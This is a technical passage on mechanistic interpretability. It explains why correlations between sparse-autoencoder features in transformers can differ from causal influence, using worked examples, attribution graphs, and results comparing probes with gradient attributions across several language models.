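The direct and total effects can disagree completely. Suppose a feature adds 0.6 to another feature, three layers later, through the skip connection. It also activates a feature in between, which subtracts 0.6 from the same target. Ablating the first feature removes both contributions, so its total effect is zero even though its direct effect is 0.6. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some neurons and attention heads erase directions, which would produce this pattern.

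Which effects count as direct depends on which features the graph includes. Balcells and colleagues use SAEs only on the residual stream, so their graph has no features between neighbouring layers, and the whole effect of one layer on the next counts as direct. Marks and colleagues also use SAEs on the attention and MLP outputs, so the part of that effect that passes through these outputs counts as indirect.

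### Edge weights in sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues express the chosen behaviour as a number $y$, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", and pick a pair of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The effect of a feature is the change in $y$ when the model processes the first input but the feature takes its value from the second. (They call this an "indirect effect", a term from causal inference for the effect that the change of input has by way of the feature.)

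Their simplest estimate of this effect is the gradient of $y$ with respect to the feature, multiplied by the difference between the feature's two values. This worked well for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so for their experiments they used integrated gradients, which combine the gradients at ten points between the two values.

An edge from an upstream feature $u$ to a downstream feature $d$ needs one more gradient, that of $d$ with respect to $u$. For two residual stream features in neighbouring layers, this gradient includes the routes through attention and the MLP, which already have edges of their own. Marks and colleagues subtract these routes:

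$$\text{weight}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial y}{\partial d}\left(\frac{\partial d}{\partial u} - \sum_k \frac{\partial d}{\partial k}\,\frac{\partial k}{\partial u}\right)\Delta u$$

Here $k$ runs over the attention and MLP nodes in between, including their reconstruction errors, and $\Delta u$ is the difference between the two values of $u$.

Suppose raising $u$ by one unit raises $d$ by 0.5, of which 0.15 comes through an MLP feature and 0.05 through an attention feature. Subtracting these leaves 0.3. If $u$ is 2 lower on the second input and each unit of $d$ adds 0.4 to $y$, the weight is $0.4 \times 0.3 \times (-2) = -0.24$.

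In Pythia-70M, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so every route from one layer to the next goes through attention, the MLP or the skip connection. The subtraction leaves the skip connection's $v_u \cdot e_d$, if $d$ is active.

Because of the factor $\partial y / \partial d$, this weight measures how much $u$ affects the output through $d$, rather than only how much $u$ affects $d$. If the output doesn't depend on $d$, the weight is zero however strongly $u$ drives $d$. A correlation score has no such factor, so the two kinds of graph can disagree even where the correlation reflects a real influence of $u$ on $d$.

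### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues get their linear edges from a substitute model built separately for each prompt. It replaces the MLPs with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input as a sum of a few features. One feature's influence on another therefore no longer has to pass through neurons that respond to many unrelated things. In the cross-layer version they use, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream, and they add the transcoder's errors back as constants so that the substitute reproduces the model's activations exactly.

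The only nonlinearity left is the threshold of each feature. The weight of an edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from the source's decoder to the target's encoder, through the skip connections and through the frozen attention heads. The sources are active features, token embeddings and errors. Their edges into a target add up to its pre-activation, much as the terms of $h_j$ did above. One backward pass from a target, with the gradient blocked at every nonlinear part of the original model, gives all its incoming edges.

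Freezing attention excludes any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" because a head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" last time. The attribution graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the head attended there. Features for "Aunt" could have a large total effect on the prediction by changing where the head attends, without any edge reflecting that effect.

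Replacing the MLPs also has a drawback, because the transcoder may reach the same outputs by different steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapses them into features in layer 1, which have direct edges to later features. Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph does not show. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the model's mechanism.

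To estimate influence along all paths, they make the edge weights positive, scale each target's incoming edges to sum to 1, and add up the products of the weights along every path between two features. They compared these estimates with ablations on 20 prompts and found a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.72. This is good evidence for the indirect paths but weaker evidence for the direct edges, which such a test is nearly bound to confirm because they follow from fixed weights. The interventions also keep attention frozen, so the test cannot detect effects that a feature has by changing attention.

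### One prompt and a whole corpus

An attribution graph describes one prompt, and its edges may not hold on another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* illustrates this with a feature for Polish surnames. An intervention on one text might show that the Polish surname feature activates a feature after the MLP. On other texts, English surnames might activate that later feature too, or the Polish surname feature might fire without activating it.

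Marks and colleagues average their edge weights over examples. When the examples all follow a template, they keep the token positions separate, so the same feature at two positions counts as two nodes. For ordinary text, they add up the effects across positions before averaging.

An average can hide effects that are strong on individual prompts. If an upstream feature raises a downstream feature by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average effect is zero. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of gene activity, ablates a feature in 200 cells and keeps an edge only if the average change is large compared with its variation and the downstream feature responds in the same direction in more than 70% of cells. The edges that remain are consistent, but the rule discards effects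 that depend on context.

The average influence also depends on which tokens are included. A feature that fires on 1,000 tokens in a million and pushes its target by 0.6 each time has an average push of 0.6 over the tokens where it fires and 0.0006 over the whole corpus.

The average push differs from the feature's average activation times the average slope if activation and slope vary together. Suppose the feature has an activation of 4 on a prompt where the slope is 0, and 1 on a prompt where the slope is 0.5. The average push is 0.25, but the product of the averages, 2.5 and 0.25, is 0.625. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, call the corresponding difference for effects on a model's output the edit-gradient covariance. They expect it to matter for ablations, where the size of the change differs from prompt to prompt.

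A correlation score summarises a corpus, so its closest causal counterpart is the average effect of one feature on the other over the same corpus. Recorded activations do not determine this average. For example, two upstream features might write different directions that always appear together in the sample. A downstream feature could read either direction and the recordings would be identical, but ablating the first upstream feature would change the downstream feature only if it reads the direction that the first one writes.

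Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this for effects on the output. If an intervention moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which they never vary across the observed text, then response functions that fit the data equally well can imply effects of any size and either sign. In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the directions that the prompts covered. This was partly because each group had at most eleven prompts, and a large corpus would cover far more directions. Gradients or interventions can supply the missing information because they use the model itself. A researcher who has only the recorded activations must make an assumption about how the model would respond to activations that never occurred in the sample.

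## The assumptions under which correlation would equal influence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Judea Pearl's causal ladder to classify claims about models. Correlations and other associations are on the lowest rung, and the effects of interventions are on the next. Evidence from one rung does not by itself justify claims on a higher one.

If all of the following assumptions held, the slope from a linear regression of the downstream feature's activation on the upstream feature's would equal the change in downstream activation that one extra unit of upstream activation causes. The correlation would be that slope multiplied by the upstream feature's standard deviation and divided by the downstream feature's.

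| Assumption | Does a transformer guarantee it? |
| --- | --- |
| The downstream feature cannot influence the upstream one | Yes, within a forward pass |
| Researchers can record everything that acts on the downstream feature | Yes for the residual stream, only partly for features |
| No common cause reaches both features by separate routes | No |
| The comparison leaves out no correlated sibling (another upstream feature that tends to fire on the same tokens) | No |
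| The downstream feature responds roughly in a straight line | No |
| The upstream feature varies enough, and separately from its siblings | No |
| The text sample resembles the text that the conclusion is about | No |

### What the architecture guarantees

Some of these assumptions are familiar from causal discovery, which tries to recover causal graphs from observations. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) lists four common ones. Two are that the graph has no loops and that the data include every common cause. The third, the causal Markov condition, is that variables the graph separates are independent in the data. The fourth, faithfulness, is the converse, that the graph separates variables that are independent in the data.

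A transformer has no loops within a forward pass. Each layer computes its output from earlier layers, and in models that generate text, attention only uses the current token and earlier ones. A layer 5 feature therefore cannot affect a layer 4 feature at the same token. During generation, it could affect layer 4 features at later tokens by changing which token comes next, but this cannot happen when researchers run a fixed text through the model.

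The second guarantee is unusual because an interpretability researcher can record every number in the model, while a medical researcher may never learn what the patients ate. The residual stream at one layer, at the current token and all earlier ones, completely determines what the next layer computes at the current token. Any common cause of two features in neighbouring layers must therefore leave a trace in the upstream layer's residual stream. The trace might be in another feature at the same token, in the reconstruction error or in a feature at an earlier token. So for neighbouring layers, a hidden common cause and an omitted sibling are the same problem. Suppose the word "panic" switches on two features in layer 4, and only one of them drives a feature in layer 5. We can attribute the other's correlation with the layer 5 feature either to the word as a common cause or to the sibling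 that drives the layer 5 feature.

A pairwise correlation does not use this guarantee. It compares one upstream feature with one downstream feature and leaves out the other 24,575 upstream features in GPT-2 small's dictionary.

Including all the other features would help, but the dictionary may have gaps. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, name four assumptions behind causal claims about SAE features: the SAE captures everything that is causally relevant, its directions are the model's own rather than an arbitrary choice, its features do not break down into simpler ones, and each feature stands for a single concept. They cite experiments by Leask and colleagues (2025), which found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. Comparing the smaller SAE's features cannot account for a sibling feature that is among the missing third.

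Lin and Liu also checked whether researchers state such assumptions. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section on assumptions, and four did not discuss them at all. This is only suggestive, because Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand. In a follow-up with 30 papers, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were unlikely to find such a section even if a paper had one.

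### Leaving out a sibling

The effect of an omitted sibling follows from a short calculation. Suppose a downstream value $h$ depends on two upstream features with activations $z_1$ and $z_2$:

$$h = a_1 z_1 + a_2 z_2$$

If the skip connection were the only route, $h$ would be the downstream pre-activation (apart from a constant), and each $a_i$ would be the dot product $v_i \cdot e_j$. Ablating feature 1 changes $h$ by $-a_1 z_1$, so $a_1$ is the feature's true influence per unit of activation.

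Now suppose a researcher records only $z_1$ and $h$ and fits a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of $z_1$ and $h$ divided by the variance of $z_1$. Substituting the formula for $h$ gives

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{Cov}(z_1, h)}{\text{Var}(z_1)} = a_1 + a_2\,\frac{\text{Cov}(z_1, z_2)}{\text{Var}(z_1)}$$

The last fraction is the slope of the line that predicts $z_2$ from $z_1$. The fitted slope equals the true influence plus a bias term, which is the product of how strongly $h$ depends on the omitted feature and how closely the omitted feature follows the recorded one. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the same product for regressions in general and notes that econometricians call it omitted-variable bias. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that the formula is pure linear algebra, so it holds whatever the causal relations are. A larger sample does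 not remove the bias.

Take $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 1$, so that the downstream value depends only on feature 2. Let the two features have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. Then

$$\text{slope} = 0 + 1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$$

The correlation between $z_1$ and $h$ is also 0.9, because $h$ equals $z_2$. But ablating feature 1 does not change $h$. Recordings of only $z_1$ and $h$ would look the same if feature 1 had a true influence of 0.9 per unit and the rest of $h$ were independent noise.

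The bias can also reverse the apparent sign of an influence. If feature 1 suppresses the downstream value with $a_1 = -0.5$ and everything else stays the same, the slope is $-0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4$, which looks like a moderate positive influence. With $a_1 = -0.9$, the slope is zero, so feature 1 has a strong effect on its target but no correlation with it, which violates faithfulness.

With a whole dictionary, every other upstream feature contributes its own product to the bias, and many small products can add up. For example, fifty features that each have an influence of 0.05 and rise by 0.2 for each unit of $z_1$ would together add 0.5 to the slope. The products could also cancel if some features excite the downstream feature and others suppress it, but we can't tell which has happened from recordings of a single pair.

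A regression on both features would recover $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the example. It uses the same recorded data under weaker assumptions, but it still requires the two features to vary separately. At a correlation of 0.9, only $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of the variance in $z_1$ is unrelated to $z_2$, and at a correlation of 1 the regression cannot separate $a_1$ from $a_2$.

### Curved responses, rare features and the choice of text

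The error caused by a curved response depends on the intervention. Suppose an upstream feature has an activation of either 0 or 5. The downstream feature rises from 0 to 1 as the upstream activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. The best straight line through the recordings has a slope of 0.2. If no sibling interferes, this slope correctly predicts that ablating the upstream feature from 5 to 0 will lower the downstream feature by 1, because both upstream values occur in the text. But it also predicts that reducing the upstream feature from 5 to 4 will lower the downstream feature by 0.2, when it would stay at 1.

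The assumption of enough variation is hardest to meet for features that rarely fire. A feature that fires on one token in a million is active on only about ten tokens in a sample of 10 million, such as the one Balcells and colleagues used. In a single short prompt, the problem affects many more features. Two features that fire only on the same single token have a correlation of 1, whatever the connection between them.

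Rare features may also be among the more important ones. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared how often features fire with whether they count as causal, across 20 SAEs of four types. In three types, rarely firing features were more likely to be causal, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. TopK SAEs showed the opposite, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The paper attributes this to the TopK rule, which ties how often a feature fires to how strongly it fires, and strength affects the gradient estimate used to label features as causal. The result therefore depends somewhat on the measure, but it gives no reason to expect the features with the most data to be the ones that matter.

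More text helps only if it contains the right variation. Joshi and colleagues note that testing whether a representation of sentiment varies independently of topic requires examples in which one changes and the other doesn't. If every text about funerals in a corpus is sad, a feature for funerals and a feature for sadness will rise and fall together however many such texts it contains. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

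The correlation between two features also depends on the text sampled, so a high score on one corpus may not hold on another, even for the same model. Two features may correlate over a general corpus because both fire in computer code and neither fires elsewhere. Within code they might be uncorrelated, and a researcher who wants to know how the model completes a function would need the correlation within code.

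### Why the recordings cannot settle the matter

Two prompts are enough to show why recorded activations cannot in general fix the effect of an intervention, as Guo and colleagues proved. Suppose an activation vector has only two entries. The first prompt produces the vector $(0, 0)$ and an output of 0, and the second produces $(1, 0)$ and an output of 1. One function that fits these observations is

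$$F(x) = x_1$$

and another is

$$F(x) = x_1 + 100\,x_2$$

The two functions agree on both prompts because the second entry is zero in each. If someone adds 0.1 to the second entry, the first function predicts no change in the output and the second predicts a rise of 10. Replacing 100 with another number can give any other prediction, including a negative one, and the function will still fit the recordings perfectly.

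The same proof works with more prompts, for any direction in which the activations never vary. Adding a term that is linear along that direction to the response function changes the effect of an intervention that moves along it, but none of the recorded outputs. Every statistic computed from the recordings therefore stays the same, including correlations, rank tests and regression coefficients. Knowing that the response is smooth does not rule out such a term, because a linear term is smooth.

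Directions in which the data don't vary are less of a problem for a large corpus than for Guo and colleagues' small groups of prompts. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 entries, and 10 million tokens would almost certainly vary at least a little in all 768 directions. The two-prompt argument, which needs a direction without variation, would then not apply at a single token. The response could still be nonlinear between the observed points, and estimates would be poor along directions with very little variation. For a large corpus, omitted siblings are probably the bigger concern.

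### Three sources of error

In a second theorem, Guo and colleagues break the error of a correlational prediction into parts. The quantity they want to predict is the attribution, the first-order effect of an intervention. If $H$ stands for the activations on a prompt, $F(H)$ for the output and $\Delta(H)$ for the change that the intervention makes to the activations, the attribution is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\right]$$

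This is the usual gradient estimate, averaged over prompts, and it takes one backward pass per prompt.

The correlational prediction comes from a probe, which here is a straight line fitted from a feature's score to the output. Multiplying the slope by the average amount by which the intervention changes the score gives the probe-implied change, $\rho$. Here $\rho$ is a predicted effect and not a correlation. The gap is

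$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The Stein residual $s$ arises because the slope of a line fitted across prompts can differ from the model's average sensitivity at those prompts. It is zero if the response is a straight line or, by a result of Charles Stein, if the activations are normally distributed. SAE activations are far from normal, however, because they are zero at most tokens.

The omitted-variable term $c$ generalizes the bias from the previous calculation. When a feature's score is high, other parts of the activation vector tend to differ too, and the fitted slope includes their effects. The intervention changes only some of those parts. The mismatch can involve siblings at the same token or activations at other tokens. If the probe uses only the final token and the ablation removes the feature at every token, the probe leaves out most of what the ablation changes.

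The edit-gradient covariance $e$ is the gap that arises when the size of the change and the model's sensitivity vary together. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so its $e$ is zero.

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each term:

| Activations | Output | Intervention | Probe-implied change | Attribution | Term that causes the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | Stein residual |
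| $(X, X)$, two identical entries | $x_2$ | Add 1 to the first entry | 1 | 0 | Omitted variable |
| 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Edit-gradient covariance |

The middle row is the extreme case of the sibling problem. The two entries are always equal in the recordings, so the first predicts the output perfectly. But the output depends only on the second, so changing the first has no effect. A regression on both entries could not separate their effects either, because the recordings contain no examples where they differ.

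In the last row, the probe is correct for the full ablation. The output is 0 at an activation of 0 and 1 at an activation of 2, so setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 1 on half the prompts and by 0.5 on average. The attribution is twice as large because it extends the slope at 2 down to 0, although the curve flattens along the way. A gap between $\rho$ and $\alpha$ therefore does not necessarily mean that the probe is wrong, so tests against actual interventions are also needed.

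### The gap in four models

Guo and colleagues ran such tests on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one residual-stream SAE per model. They wrote prompts for eleven tasks, including naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers, and measured the log probability of the correct answer. They used about 7,000 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to evaluate them.

Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that the selection method ranked first for this task only moved the probability to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations much less. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards to illustrate the gap, so the averages over all prompts are better evidence.

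They compared each prompt only with others that had the same task, answer and length. Without this restriction, a probe would mostly measure how prompts with one answer differ from prompts with another. When they pooled all the prompts of a task, these differences made up a median of 63% to 82% of the coefficient, so a slope can depend heavily on the choice of text.

| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Gradient has the right sign | Probe has the right sign |
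| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The first column covers steering by a fixed amount, where the edit-gradient covariance is zero. The probe coefficient was typically more than twenty times the attribution. The median Stein residual was 58–92% of the coefficient and the median omitted-variable term was 41–59%, so neither curvature nor omitted variables alone explain the gap.

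Some of the gap comes from noise, since coefficients from such small groups of prompts can easily come out too large. Guo and colleagues simulated the case where the true coefficient equalled the attribution and any measured difference came from noise. The median share was then about 23% for GPT-2 and 17% for Llama, but only 8% and 7% for the two Gemma models. In every model, all 20,000 simulated medians were above the observed one, so noise cannot account for the whole gap. Still, a "few percent" probably exaggerates the true gap, especially in the Gemma models. Tests of individual feature-task combinations found a clear gap in 227 of 756.

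The table's other two columns show how often each method correctly predicted whether ablating a single feature would raise or lower the log probability. The probe's figures look worse than guessing, but Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a miss. Their probe uses only the final token of the prompt, so it predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive there.

In 548 of the same 756 combinations, the attribution of the ablation was large enough to count. The probe predicted exactly zero in 213 of these because the feature never fired at the final token, and it predicted a negligible change in another four. Of the remaining 331 predictions, 217 (about 66%) had the same sign as the attribution, which is better than chance. When the signs agreed, the probe still overstated the attribution by a median factor of 7.5 to 11.

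Guo and colleagues also tried a probe on the feature's activation averaged over all tokens of the prompt, which is closer to the recordings behind a correlation graph. This removed the zero predictions. But the attribution was only about 6–17% of what the probe predicted, and the two had opposite signs in 16–52% of cases, depending on the model. The choice of token therefore explains the first probe's many zero predictions, but not why both probes overestimated the effects.

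Guo and colleagues compared the attribution with actual steering on 380 combinations chosen for their large probe coefficients, pushing the activations a small distance along the feature's direction and back. In all 380, the attribution had the right sign and was closer to the measured effect than the probe coefficient was. This is an easy test, since a gradient should predict the effect of a small step. A step as large as the feature's maximum activation is a harder test, and the attribution still came closer than the probe coefficient in at least 98% of the combinations that the original selection method had chosen. At five times that size, the attribution was off by more than half of its own value in most of them.

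The difference also affects which features a researcher would choose. Guo and colleagues selected sets of up to ten features, either by their correlation with the output or by their attribution, and ablated each set on new prompts. The attribution sets had the larger average effect in all 28 combinations of model and task. This comparison somewhat favours attribution, because the attribution sets were chosen to maximise a first-order estimate of the effect that the test measures. But researchers who select features for ablation usually want features with this effect, and correlation was poor at finding them.

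The experiments cover one layer per model, and only 23 combinations for Llama were suitable for the main analysis. Guo and colleagues also warn that attribution is a first-order measure that does not show whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient for it, or the only mechanism behind it. Some of their confidence intervals are too narrow. In simulations with sparse activations, nominal 95% intervals for the Stein residual contained the true value only 82–84% of the time. Guo and colleagues still consider correlations useful for finding candidate features.

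### From the output to a downstream feature

All these results are about a feature's effect on the model's output. Applying them to one feature's effect on another is an inference that Guo and colleagues do not make or test.

If a downstream pre-activation replaces the output, the error of a correlational prediction should still split into the same three terms. The only property of log probabilities that the theorems use is that they are a smooth function of the upstream activations. In models with smooth MLP neurons, a downstream pre-activation is also a smooth function of the upstream residual stream, because it is computed by normalisation, attention, the MLP and a dot product.

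Activations are harder to treat as smooth functions, because a JumpReLU or TopK feature's activation jumps when it crosses the threshold. Correlation graphs use activations for both features. For the upstream feature, Guo and colleagues' main probe uses the projection of the residual stream onto the feature's decoder direction instead of its activation. This projection varies even at tokens where the feature is inactive.

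The measured sizes should not carry over. A log probability depends on everything the model does after the SAE's layer, so the response can become nonlinear at many points. Between neighbouring layers, the skip connection passes the upstream feature's contribution on linearly, so the Stein residual is likely to be smaller. There is no similar reason for the omitted-variable term to shrink, since siblings that fire on the same tokens are just as correlated whatever the target is. For a pass-through feature, the direct contribution may be large enough to outweigh this bias. For example, if the siblings add 0.1, a true influence of 1 gives a slope of 1.1, which is nearly right, but a true influence of 0.02 gives a slope of 0.12, which is six times the true value.

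## Correlation without influence: edges that are not there

An edge in a correlation graph is false if changing the upstream feature would not change the downstream feature. The clearest cases are edges between features in two separate models, because neither feature can influence the other.

### Features in separate models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched features across models by activation correlation to find out whether different language models learn similar features, not to measure influence. They ran the same text through two models that split text into the same tokens, so they could compare activations token by token. For each feature in one SAE, they computed its correlation with every feature in the other SAE and kept the best match.

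Lan and colleagues paired features from layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct with features from layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B. The mean correlation was 0.66 among the 7% of pairs that passed several filters. The researchers dropped features that responded to punctuation or padding, and they required the two features in a pair to share a word among the tokens that activated them most strongly. The roughly 2,300 remaining pairs had a high average correlation, even though ablating a feature in one model cannot change anything in a run of the other.

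Such matches need both shared text and models that respond to it in similar ways. Lan and colleagues compared SAEs for Pythia-70M with SAEs for a copy of the model in which all weights except the embeddings were random. Only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, compared with 2–4% for SAEs they trained the same way on intact models. Much of the matching therefore depends on what the models have learned, and models that learn from similar text seem to learn similar features.

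Two layers of one model also process the same text, and they have more in common than two separate models do. Correlations like those between the Llama models presumably exist between layers too, in addition to any caused by one layer influencing the other.

### Separate routes through one model

Within a single model, a false edge can arise when one word adds two directions to the residual stream and each feature reads a different one. Let $p$ and $q$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose the word "panic" adds $4s\,p + 2s\,q$, where the strength $s$ varies with context. The upstream feature reads and writes $p$, and the downstream feature reads $q$. For simplicity, assume that attention and the MLP don't change either direction and that neither feature has a threshold above zero.

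| Strength $s$ | Upstream activation | Downstream activation | Downstream activation after ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation is exactly 1. But the dot product of $p$ and $q$ is zero, so the upstream feature contributes nothing through the skip connection and ablating it has no effect.

SAE training makes this arrangement less likely. If $p$ and $q$ always appear in the same proportion, an SAE can express both with a single feature in the direction $(4p + 2q)/\sqrt{20}$, which incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two features. This feature has an activation of $\sqrt{20}\,s$ and a dot product of $2/\sqrt{20}$ with $q$. It therefore contributes $2s$ to the downstream feature, which is all of that feature's activation. Ablating it would switch the downstream feature off, so the edge would be real. The edge is false only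 if the SAE left $q$ in its reconstruction error or assigned it to another feature, or if the information that the downstream feature reads arrives only after the upstream layer.

Two features can correlate without one influencing the other when attention adds information between their layers. For example, the word "Faso" almost always follows "Burkina". Suppose that each word is one token, that a layer 4 feature detects "Faso", and that an attention head between layers 4 and 5 copies information from the previous token. A layer 5 feature then detects that the previous token was "Burkina". If each feature fires on 500 tokens in a sample of 10 million, and they share 490 of those tokens, their on/off values have a correlation of 0.98. This is above the 0.95 cut-off that Balcells and colleagues use. However, the layer 5 feature doesn't depend on the "Faso" feature if the head finds the previous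 token by its position. The layer 4 SAE also couldn't have merged the two directions, because the information about "Burkina" had not yet reached the "Faso" token.

Neuroscientists have the same problem and call it common drive. *Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals* (2025) describes it with a matrix $A$ of connection strengths, in which each row lists the inputs of one neuron. The product

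$$B = A A^{\top}$$

measures how much two neurons share the same inputs. If two neurons each receive a connection of strength 0.5 from a third and no other input, their entry in $B$ is 0.25, even though no synapse connects them. The paper warns that links inferred from the attention weights of a transformer trained on neural activity will often reflect such shared inputs instead of synapses.

### Concepts that occur together

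Two features can also correlate because the text tends to mention their concepts together. The strength of this correlation depends on whether it is computed over tokens or over longer blocks of text. Suppose 100 of 1,000 blocks of 256 tokens are recipes. In each recipe, a feature for "teaspoon" fires on three tokens and a feature for "salt" on three others, and neither fires elsewhere. Their correlation is about −0.001 over tokens, because they never fire on the same token, but 1 over blocks, because they fire in exactly the same blocks.

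Scoring tokens gives less protection when features stay active throughout a passage. Suppose an upstream recipe feature fires on every token of the 100 recipe blocks, and a downstream instruction feature fires on every token of 120 blocks, including all the recipes. Their correlation is 0.90. The recipe feature could be helping to activate the instruction feature, or the verbs could be activating the instruction feature regardless of the food. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) notes that a co-occurrence edge shows that two concepts recur together but not how they are related.

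Correlations between concepts also affect which features an SAE learns. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) mentions feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few features mixes the directions of correlated concepts. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found in experiments with artificial data that its training algorithm recovered the true features only while their co-occurrence stayed below a critical level.

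In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how correlations between concepts affect SAE features in language models. They generated about 383,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and used a hidden common cause to correlate pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science. They then trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and measured how well the best single feature tracked each concept. Most methods, including probes trained with the correct labels, got worse once the correlation between concepts exceeded 0.5. One contrastive SAE variant kept performing well until the correlation reached 1.

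If a "science" feature has absorbed some positive sentiment, it could correlate with a positivity feature in the next layer even on new text where the two concepts vary independently. Changing the text sample would then not remove the edge. But the edge might partly reflect real influence, because the feature's decoder may also write some of the sentiment direction, in which case the "science" label is wrong.

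Mueller and colleagues also found that SAEs spread each concept over many features. A probe for a concept needed at least ten features before adding more brought diminishing returns. Ten such features in each of two neighbouring layers give 100 possible edges. If all these features fired on similar tokens, correlation would suggest all 100 edges, but if each upstream feature drove only one downstream feature, 90 of them would be false. The number is probably lower in practice, since features that share a concept may fire on different tokens.

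Measures based on correlation did not show how the features behaved under intervention. Most features responded to only one concept, but steering a feature generally affected several concepts, even with SAEs trained on text in which the concepts were independent.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* offers some contrary evidence. It compared edges found by ablation with a graph based on pointwise mutual information, and concluded that co-activation reflects genuine information flow. In this view, ablation mainly adds the direction, size and sign of each effect. But the two graphs selected their upstream features by different criteria, and in at least part of the comparison they had no upstream features in common. Where the graphs start from different features, their agreement cannot show that any particular edge is real.

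### Features that pass through

The strongest chains in a correlation graph often consist of pass-through features. It is debatable whether the edges between these features are false. Ablating the upstream feature does change the downstream one, but the layer between them may have computed nothing new.

Much of the residual stream carries over from one layer to the next. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that the activations of neighbouring layers correlated at more than 0.8 even in the earliest layers. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) fitted the best linear map from each layer's vectors to the next layer's and got scores close to 1 in every model it tested. The scores fell considerably when it subtracted the previous layer's vector to leave only what the layer added.

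Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, extended the comparison to layers further apart. They predicted the later layer's activation vector from the earlier one with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

$$h^{(\text{later})} \approx A\,h^{(\text{earlier})} + c$$

The map explained a large fraction of the later variance in Pythia-1.4B, where the chosen layers were six apart, and in Gemma 2 9B, where they were four to eight apart. In Gemma, the fraction fell as the distance grew. Models differ in this respect. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that a linear approximation explains about 95% of the variance in every GPT-2 block it lists, but only 17% in the first block of Mistral 7B and 93% in the last. (A block is a whole layer, with its attention and MLP.)

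In the simplest pass-through case, an upstream feature has an activation of 3, and its decoder direction is also the encoder direction of the downstream feature. If the layer between them leaves this direction unchanged, the downstream activation is also 3, and ablating the upstream feature reduces it to 0. By the usual definition, the upstream feature therefore influences the downstream one. This influence also depends on the layer, which could have erased the information. And someone who wants to suppress information about panic, for example, needs to know where it goes next, even if no layer transforms it.

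Two SAEs for the same layer show why this definition may be too broad. Lan and colleagues trained two on a one-layer model, changing only the random seed, and matched their features by decoder direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9. Suppose we ablate a feature in the first SAE, rebuild the activation vector and encode it with the second SAE. If the encoder directions match as well as the decoder directions, the matching feature's pre-activation would fall by about 0.9 times the ablated feature's activation. But both features are measurements of the same vector, and the model computes neither from the other. An ablation test gives much the same result for a pass-through feature.

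Whether to keep pass-through edges therefore depends on the purpose of the graph. They predict what an intervention will do, but they mislead anyone trying to find the layer where the model computes something. Balcells and colleagues say that these features occupy dictionary entries without contributing new information. It seems best to keep the edges and mark them as copies, because unmarked copies can obscure the weaker edges where a layer computes something new.

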